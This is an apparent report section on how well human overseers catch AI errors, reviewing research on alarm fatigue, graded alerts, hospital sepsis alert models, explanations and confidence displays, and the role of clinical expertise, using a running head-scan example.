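The cost rule assumes that the overseer acts on every alert. In practice, frequent false alarms make people respond more slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and people in hospitals usually call it alarm fatigue.

Manzey and colleagues studied this effect in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students did arithmetic while running a simulated chemical plant, where they decided whether to rework containers that an alarm had flagged. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The experimenters varied how common faulty containers were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were correct. Participants couldn't inspect the containers themselves.

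By the second block of trials, participants whose alarm was right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of alarms, while those whose alarm was right at least 70% of the time responded to almost all. Of the 35 people whose alarm was right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

Ignoring these alarms was often sensible. Participants lost as many points for a wrong response as for a missed fault, so they gained nothing by responding to alarms that were usually false, and they earned more from the arithmetic. A radiologist faces different stakes, and she can look at the scan. When Manzey and colleagues let participants check alarms against other data in the second experiment, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small when checking took more effort, but the workload from a simultaneous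 task did affect the result. An alert that opens the scan at the suspicious spot may therefore help more than a slightly better threshold, provided the radiologist has time to look.

Psychologists distinguish "compliance", which is acting on an alarm, from "reliance", which is not acting when there is no alarm. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed events reduce reliance. In the first experiment, participants seldom intervened when the light was green, except in the group where a green light was right only 41% of the time. Two people in that group came to treat nearly every green light as an alarm. However, Manzey and colleagues cite studies in which false alarms also made people trust silence less, so the two responses are not completely separate.

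People do not always respond better to more reliable alerts. In a driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. Other simulator studies have found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. The laboratory figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting exactly how many alerts a particular department will ignore.

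Some aids are so unreliable that people would do better without them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) puts this threshold at a reliability of around 75%, or a d′ of about 1.35, citing work that includes a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. People may keep relying on an aid that falls below this threshold.

A provider shouldn't apply the 75% figure when errors are rare, because the looser head-scan alert gives the right signal for 89.5% of readings even though seven in ten of its alerts are false. The d′ figure is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Both head-scan settings pass it comfortably, but the five-model check described in the previous section, with a d′ of about 1.1, would fail if every disagreement triggered an alert.

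### Alerts that show likelihood

A graded alert tells the overseer how likely an error is, typically with a yellow warning for a possible problem and a red alarm for a probable one. Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed graded alerts in 1988, calling them "likelihood alarms". *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) found that participants reported more trust in graded alerts than in ordinary ones and performed better on the alert task and their other work. They did best when they could also check alerts against raw data.

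*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk), a follow-up with 44 students, shows where the benefit comes from. Each system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and raised 68 alerts. The last column below is an estimate that assumes participants chose at random among alerts of the same colour, since they had no other information.

| Alert system | Responses to each kind of alert | Faults caught, of 30 (estimate) |
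|---|---|---|
| One level | 38 of 68 alarms | 16 |
| Two levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 18 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 |

Participants with graded alerts responded to every red alarm and mostly ignored the yellow warnings. They made significantly fewer unnecessary repairs but did not miss significantly fewer faults, because some of the yellow warnings were for real faults. If overseers of the head-scan tool ignored its yellow warnings too, those warnings would be little better than no alert.

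In the three-level group, people treated yellow almost like green, which suggests that a single, stricter threshold might work as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this with 60 students in *Do we really need more stages?*. Participants missed the fewest faults with the strict one-level alarm, even though it left more faults unflagged. Based on the previous study's figures, a threshold at that level would flag about 23 of the 30 faults, compared with 29 for the loose alarm. But participants acted on every strict alarm and ignored many loose ones.

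The same could happen with the head-scan alert. If the radiologist acts on all of the stricter alerts, she catches 25 errors. The looser setting flags 40 errors, so she has to act on more than 62.5% of its alerts to catch more. In the two student experiments with a loose one-level alarm, participants acted on 56% and about 70% of alerts, one below that threshold and one above it.

These results may not hold outside the laboratory. Nearly a third of the containers were faulty, and in the comparison of strict and loose alarms nobody could check an alert. Wickens and Colcombe also found no advantage for graded alerts. A provider has another reason to hesitate over a strict threshold, because a patient's lawyer will ask why the system did not flag a bleed when it had the evidence. Where checking is quick, a looser threshold with accurately graded alerts seems better.

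### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Hospitals use software to warn staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The same arithmetic applies to these alerts about a patient's condition as to alerts about an AI system's errors.

The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. It recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, and the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays, yet it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find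 one who had it.

The model was also much worse at ranking patients than Epic had reported. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when a clinician intervened, so the model partly learned to predict what clinicians had already noticed.

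Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version in all four. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was only 13% to 26%, largely because sepsis was rare. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A vendor that ships one fixed threshold to every hospital would therefore give some hospitals far more alerts than others.

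The predictive value also depends on what counts as one alert. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 stays in a Boston-area hospital network that used the second version without adapting it to local patients. The share of correct alerts was 14.5% when judged once per patient, but about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, when predictions were judged repeatedly during each stay. The second figure is closer to what a nurse would experience.

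Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the load on staff. Wong, Currey and colleagues estimated that muting alerts for eight hours after each one would substantially reduce their number, though most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found that early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, so muting could hide later, correct alerts. With muting, the AUC for repeated predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. A safer design might allow a new alert during the muted period if the patient's score rises sharply.

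An alert threshold that suits a hospital one month can fail the next. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model around the arrival of COVID-19. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 within weeks, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been right, but staff still had to deal with them. A hospital should track alerts per overseer and decide in advance who may change the threshold.

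Most of these studies measured the number and accuracy of alerts, not whether staff ignored them. Two others include some evidence of how staff responded. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports that an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The replacement used a threshold meant to avoid alert fatigue, which meant accepting a hit rate of 76% instead of the 80% target. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 participants worked with a patient monitor's default alarm limits and 15 with limits adjusted to the patient's condition. The adjusted limits produced fewer alarms and a higher response rate, which is an improvement only if they still catch real emergencies.

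### Wording, prominence, grouping and timing

An alert's wording should match its predictive value. Wiczorek and colleagues used the messages "potentially too high", "probably too high" and "too high" for their three levels. They suggest that people may not regard a false warning as a mistake if it was worded only as a possibility. The head-scan alert could read "Possible calcification marked as blood; about 3 in 10 alerts like this are right". The radiologist would then know where to look and how far to trust the alert, but the hospital has to update the figure when the tool or its patients change.

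An alert's prominence should depend on both how likely an error is and how much harm it could do. A probable missed bleed may justify a message that the radiologist has to answer before she signs the report. A slightly blurred image needs only a mark beside the scan. If both produce the same red box, she has to open each one to learn which matters.

A system should group alerts that have a common cause. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1972 study in which a skilled operator facing seven simultaneous alarms appeared never to use more than four, and often used only one. If a new scanner setting triggers 60 image warnings in a morning, a single message that names the scanner and lists the affected scans will be easier to act on than 60 separate ones. The list has to stay accessible because one of the patients may need urgent attention.

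An alert must also leave the overseer enough time to understand it and act. Suppose a surgeon will decide on treatment 60 minutes after a scan. If the radiologist may take 15 minutes to see an alert, 5 to reread the scan and 10 to reach the surgeon, the alert has to arrive within 30 minutes of the scan. Among the sepsis cases that Epic's second model flagged in the Boston-area study, the median warning came two hours before onset, but a quarter came 45 minutes or less before it.

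However, *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that a very early warning is more likely to prove false, because the expected danger may never arrive. A provider could design the system to give a quiet notice early and a stronger alert once the evidence is firmer, as long as the stronger alert still leaves the overseer enough time to act. The draft European standard's heading on a "reaction timeframe" would be a natural place to require providers to calculate whether it does.

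### What happens to cases without an alert

The main objection to alerts, and a serious one, is that overseers learn to ignore whatever is not flagged. In the running example, the overseer caught 30 of the tool's 50 errors without any alert. If she now has the stricter alert, recognises every error it flags and accepts every other reading, she catches 25, five fewer than without the alert. If she instead reads the unflagged scans as carefully as before, she also finds about 15 of the remaining 25, for a total of 40.

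Experiments give some reason to expect the worse result. In the chemical-plant simulation, no student regularly overrode green lights until fewer than 80% of them were correct. Silence from the head-scan alert would be correct about 97% of the time at the stricter setting and 99% at the looser one. However, the students could not inspect a container, so overriding a green light meant guessing. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) is more relevant to a radiologist, who can inspect the scan. It found that people needed less evidence to agree with an alarm system than to disagree with it. In the flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, busy participants also often overlooked failures that an automated routine had not flagged.

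Random checks of unflagged cases, often proposed to offset this habit, would catch few errors directly. At the stricter setting, 956 scans a month have no alert, and 25 of those contain an error. If the radiologist rechecks 50 at random, her sample will contain one or two errors on average and, at her usual hit rate, she will notice fewer than one.

Random checks are more useful for measuring what the alert misses. After six months the hospital would have rechecked 300 unflagged scans. If follow-up confirmed eight errors among them, the hospital could estimate that between 13 and 49 unflagged errors occur each month. That range is wide, but without the checks the hospital would have no estimate. A sudden rise in the errors found by these checks could also reveal a new kind of error that the alert doesn't detect.

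It is uncertain whether the checks also keep overseers attentive, and there seems to be no direct experimental evidence. The low-prevalence effect is a reason to doubt it. A radiologist who knows that a scan is a random check knows it is almost certainly fine, and may skim it. The system could present random checks as ordinary alerts. But adding 50 checks to 44 real alerts would reduce the share of alerts that contain an error from 57% to about 28%, which would undo most of the benefit of the stricter threshold.

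It therefore seems better to label random checks as such, keep them out of the alert queue and set aside time for the radiologist to do them. If a hospital needs her to catch unflagged errors, not just count them, it has to give her enough time to read every scan.

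## Do explanations and confidence scores help overseers notice errors?

Once a radiologist opens a head scan, with or without an alert, she has to decide whether the tool read it correctly. Providers often display a confidence score or an explanation of why the system produced its output to help her decide. Experiments on these aids have had mixed results. Some explanations help people catch errors, many make no difference, and some make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

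An explanation can help an overseer notice an error if it makes the output easier to check or reveals a reason she recognises as wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer.

### How an explanation can expose an error

Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the system also draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok compares this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are probably very slow to find but quick to check.

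The check works in only one direction, because a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, the head-scan tool can show where it marked blood but not where it missed a bleed, so explanations that point to evidence are likely to help least with missed bleeds.

A coloured patch over a calcification shows where the tool found its evidence, but the overseer may still not know whether the bright spot is blood or calcium. The spot's measured density would be more useful because it is evidence about the patient, rather than a description of how the tool reached its answer. Calcium is usually denser than fresh blood, so the measurement can help the overseer distinguish them.

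An explanation can also expose an error by revealing a bad reason. If a lung cancer tool highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has grounds to distrust it. According to Fok, this seldom works because a system can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the calcification, or right for a bad one. In the second case, the overseer may reject a correct answer or have to do the whole task herself.

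### The main forms of explanation

| Form | What the overseer might see | How it could reveal an error | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features or image regions | A coloured patch on the scan | The patch covers something irrelevant | The tool looked at the right spot but misread it |
| Similar past cases | Earlier scans with confirmed diagnoses | The earlier scans differ in a way that matters | The scans look alike but the diagnoses differ |
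| Counterfactual | "With two more years of experience, this applicant would have passed" | The deciding factor should not matter | The factor sounds reasonable but the score is wrong |
| The model's workings | The weight given to each factor | One weight is absurd | There is too much to read |
| Written reasons | A paragraph in support of the output | It contains a false fact or a faulty step | It is fluent, and she can't check its facts |
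| Cited sources | A link to a passage in the patient's record | The passage doesn't support the claim | She doesn't open the link, or the record is wrong |
| Description of known failures | "Often marks calcifications as blood" | The case fits the description | Nobody has described this kind of error |

A counterfactual shows what change in the input would have changed the output. A description of known failures covers the system's past performance, not why it produced the present output, so it isn't strictly an explanation.

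People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them detect errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 118 people saw either counterfactuals or one of two kinds of highlighting. Counterfactuals scored significantly higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not experts, and a person can be satisfied with the explanation of a wrong answer.

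### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Many studies report only how often people reached the right decision overall. That figure combines two quite different situations:

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy when the system is right + p × accuracy when the system is wrong

Here p is the proportion of the system's outputs that are wrong. If p is 5%, a gain of one percentage point on correct outputs cancels out a loss of 19 points on wrong ones.

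Suppose that explanations make the overseer in the running example more willing to accept the head-scan tool's readings but no better at telling correct readings from incorrect ones, so her d′ stays at 1.5. If she catches 20 of the tool's 50 errors instead of 30, her false alarms fall from 95 to about 35. She then judges 935 of the 1,000 readings correctly instead of 885, so a study of overall accuracy would show a clear improvement even though she misses ten more errors.

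Some experiments can't show whether explanations lead people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* considered only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, so any display that persuaded people to follow the advice would have raised accuracy. The paper's limitations section acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

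A related problem is that when the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their accuracy simply by making them agree with the AI more often. In a study of fake hotel reviews cited in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI about 75%.

### Highlights and heatmaps

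To avoid that problem, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

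On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out.

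Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could have judged those reviews correctly on their own, so participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Participants received feedback after every answer, which overseers seldom get.

The team also tried to keep people from accepting the AI's answers too readily by showing evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because they still had to find the right answer themselves when they doubted the AI. Doubt alone might help more when an overseer can send the case to a colleague.

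*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested AI explanations in a randomised study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. Each clinician saw three cases with a standard model's predictions and three with those of a deliberately biased model. About half also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%.

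| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps were associated with a gain of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have helped modestly, but they would have offset only part of the harm.

This result is discouraging because the biased model's reasons were plainly bad. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) reports that one model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and that its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. They can recognize a highlighted patch over the ribs as a warning only if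 they know that the patch shows what drove the model's answer and that the answer should have been based on another part of the image.

The experiments by Bansal and Jabbour predate 2025, but the 2026 systematic review of medical imaging gives little reason to expect better results from heatmaps. In one of the stronger studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap added, but the second gain was not significant. These are again overall figures, so they don't show how accurate the neurosurgeons were when the AI was wrong.

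### Showing how the model works

Another approach is to show the overseer how the model calculates its predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some people could also see how the model calculated each price, for instance by adding $350,000 for every bathroom. The model used two features of the apartment for some participants and eight for others.

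To test whether people would catch a large mistake, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it ignored the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who were shown the model's formula could have spotted the mistake, because the formula added $350,000 for each extra bathroom. Yet in the first two experiments, they corrected the price less than people who weren't shown it.

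People who could see the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output, so they had understood it. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved people's estimates, which no longer differed significantly between those who could see the formula and those who couldn't.

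This suggests that, for the head-scan tool, a notice such as "this patient has had brain surgery" may help overseers more than a detailed explanation of how the model works. But the participants were members of the public working with one simple model, so engineers looking for faults in a system could well benefit from seeing how it works. The researchers, for example, used the model's visible formula to work out which apartments it would get wrong.

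### Making errors cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong answers are often making a choice about effort. Checking takes work and accepting the answer takes almost none, so people check when the likely benefit justifies the work. In a simple version of this argument, a check is worthwhile if:

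p × value of catching an error > cost of checking

If 5% of readings are wrong and a check that always finds the error takes 30 seconds, checking is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than ten minutes of the overseer's time. An explanation that shortens the check to five seconds lowers that threshold to 100 seconds.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall.

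In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the route, probably because those mazes took so much work to solve alone. Written directions for the same route, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

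The clearest result came from a version that coloured the route blue after it passed through a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. However, software that can tell where a route breaks the rules could withdraw the answer instead of marking the error. The result shows that people act on obvious evidence of an error, but a provider seldom has such evidence to display. For example, a heatmap for a wrong reading can look just like one for a correct reading.

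### Thinking first, and knowing where the system fails

A designer can also make people think before they see the advice or its explanation. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach, called "cognitive forcing", on people making decisions about nutrition, for example by making them wait for an explanation. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

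In signal detection terms, those results could mean that cognitive forcing mainly made people readier to object. The third apartment experiment suggests that thinking first may do more than that. Participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who could see its formula then corrected its large mistakes as well as everyone else did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that estimating first helped people notice the odd apartment. But this requires the overseer to do much of the task herself, so the AI saves her much less time.

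Another option is to tell people where the system tends to go wrong. Fok gives the example of automatic exposure on a camera. Experienced photographers usually rely on it but override it in snow because they know it often gets the exposure wrong in bright scenes. They don't need to know how the camera calculated the exposure.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera and colleagues set three requirements for such descriptions. They should be actionable, so that people know when to override the system and what to do instead. For example, "often marks calcifications as blood; check the density" is actionable, while "less accurate on some unusual scans" is not. Descriptions should also be short and simple enough to remember, and they should cover failures that are common or have serious consequences.

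Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, report that descriptions of a system's known failure patterns improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so the improvement wasn't just a greater readiness to reject output. The descriptions cover only patterns that someone has already found, so they offer no protection against new kinds of error, and the provider has to revise them whenever an update changes how the system fails.

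### How people respond to confidence scores

A confidence score can also help an overseer decide which cases to check. In the review tasks used by Bansal and colleagues, the AI made eight errors in 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. The researchers had corrected the scores' calibration before the experiment. The explanations may have added so little partly because overseers could already identify most of the doubtful cases from the score.

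The remaining error had a confidence of roughly 89% or more. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may find such confident errors hard and slow to identify. A high score may even discourage the overseer from looking. Their experiment can't show how much the score itself helped, because everyone who received a recommendation also saw a score.

People may respond less strongly to an AI tool's overall error rate than they should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who saw one error bid 27 cents on average, those who saw three bid 24, and those who saw five bid 21.

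If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they saw, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. Bids fell by only six cents across this 20-cent range. Part of the gap may be because participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves and may have doubted their own skill. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, so overseers may not treat a surprising failure on a simple case as a special warning.

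How much people say they trust a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. In the first apartment experiment, people who could see the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, but their price estimates followed the model no more closely. To find out whether a confidence display works, a provider should therefore measure what overseers do, not just ask how much they trust the system.

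### Written reasons, sources and warnings from language models

Language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer, even a wrong one. Such a reason is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the same model wrote both. For example, if a model rejects a job applicant and explains that she "has never managed a team", this sounds like a fact from her CV, but the model may have made it up.

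Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, most involving language models, of how people respond to errors by AI advisers. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on answers, whether or not they were correct. People also rated the answers as better and asked fewer follow-up questions. Source citations and noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers.

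Blanchard and colleagues think sources work better than explanations because a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. In the hiring example, a link to the relevant line of the CV would let the recruiter check the claim in seconds. If the model could not find such a line, the display should show that. But a source helps only if someone opens it, and an overseer with 200 applications to review may treat the link itself as proof.

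General warnings have worked less well. The standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning and information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. A notice that applies equally to every answer doesn't help an overseer decide which answers to check.

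More specific warnings may do better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. According to its title, warnings reduced how much of the bias they picked up. One experiment varied how the researchers presented information about the particular AI participants would use. Such information is closer to a description of known failures than to a standard disclaimer, which may explain the better result.

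Blanchard and colleagues also report that marking the parts of an answer in which a model has low confidence can change people's behaviour. A medical summary, for example, could mark one doubtful dose instead of attaching a caution to the whole page. In another study, matching the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy.

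Most of these studies involved people using AI for their own tasks, such as choosing a car, rather than overseers whose job was to find errors. Overseers may check more carefully, but research on monitoring suggests that they will become less careful when errors are rare. The studies also seldom show why an aid worked. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. When people accept a wrong answer despite a citation, it matters whether they never opened the source or misread it.

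### Why the results conflict

Fok's table of earlier research offers one way to reconcile the results. It covers 29 comparisons from 25 papers and shows whether people given AI recommendations with explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 24 of the comparisons, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. People with explanations failed to outperform both in 21 of those. They succeeded in the other three, but so did people shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence. In the remaining five comparisons, the explanation allowed verification, and people with explanations outperformed both.

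The pattern is striking but less conclusive than it looks. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is a matter of degree. Bansal and colleagues had earlier noted that one of the five successes, a trivia experiment, was published without the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used, which makes it hard to be sure that people with the AI beat the AI alone. The table also shows overall performance, so it is only indirect evidence about error detection.

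Ease of checking also can't explain every result. The apartment formula made the model's mistake easy to verify, yet people who saw it did worse. Gaube and colleagues' preconditions for monitoring explain more of the evidence: an overseer must have relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Highlighted words in a beer review often didn't contain enough information to show that the AI was wrong. The apartment formula did, but people seem to have overlooked what was odd about the apartment among all the numbers. The bone density heatmaps showed that the AI had a bad reason for its output, but most clinicians apparently didn't recognise it as bad.

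The remedy depends on the failure. If the highlights don't contain the evidence, the provider has to show something else, such as a measurement or a source. If people overlook the evidence, the display should show less and point out what is unusual about the case. If people misinterpret it, they need to know what a normal explanation looks like and what the system should have based its answer on.

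## Does expertise help people catch an AI system's errors?

People who know more about a task, or about AI, might be better at recognising a wrong answer or a bad explanation. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a common view from earlier research that experts tend to reject correct AI advice (under-reliance), while novices tend to accept wrong advice (over-reliance).

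Experts might catch more of an AI system's errors because they reject its outputs more readily. They would then also reject more correct outputs, which fits the common view that experts rely on AI too little. But if experts are better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones (a higher d′), they could catch more errors while rejecting fewer correct outputs, and the common view would be wrong. Researchers can tell which is true only if they record how people respond to both correct and wrong outputs.

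### Experience with mammograms and brain scans

Most of the research compares levels of domain expertise, meaning skill in the task itself. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

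*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how well nine readers found aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. They read every scan both ways. The last two columns of the table cover only scans that the AI had marked falsely.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI mark |
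|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points. If suggestions were wrong on 30% of mammograms, as in the main part of the experiment, the very experienced group would be nearly ten points more accurate overall than the inexperienced group. If suggestions were wrong on only 5% and the radiologists responded in the same way, the gap would be less than four points. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could therefore easily overlook the value of experience.

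When reading without AI, all three groups did about equally well on the brain scans that the AI had marked falsely. The inexperienced readers could recognise most of these scans as clear, but they often failed to once a mark appeared. Experience seems to have protected people from the AI's influence, not just made them better at reading scans.

The brain-scan finding needs confirmation because each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, apparently from three readers who each saw ten falsely marked scans. One unusually sceptical expert could have changed the result considerably. The finding also concerns only false marks. Similarly, in the mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. Neither finding shows how much experience helps when the AI misses a tumour or an aneurysm.

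### Radiologists and other doctors

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from X-rays and short case histories, and was given a correct diagnosis as advice for six patients and a wrong one for two. People had written all the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI system and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

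Of the radiologists, 28.3% rejected both wrong diagnoses, 27.5% accepted both, and the remaining 44.2% must have rejected one. The radiologists' average accuracy on wrong advice was therefore about 50% (28.3% + 44.2%/2). The same calculation gives 38% for the other doctors. These figures are hit rates, because a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as correct whatever alternative she proposed.

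Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were about 38 points more accurate. This implies that radiologists rejected about 10% of correct advice and the other doctors about 25%. The less expert doctors therefore accepted more wrong advice and rejected more correct advice.

If these rates held for the head-scan tool, with its 50 errors in 1,000 readings, the radiologists would catch 25 errors and wrongly object to about 91 correct readings. The other doctors would catch 19 errors and wrongly object to about 234 correct readings. If the other doctors were made more sceptical, they would wrongly object to even more.

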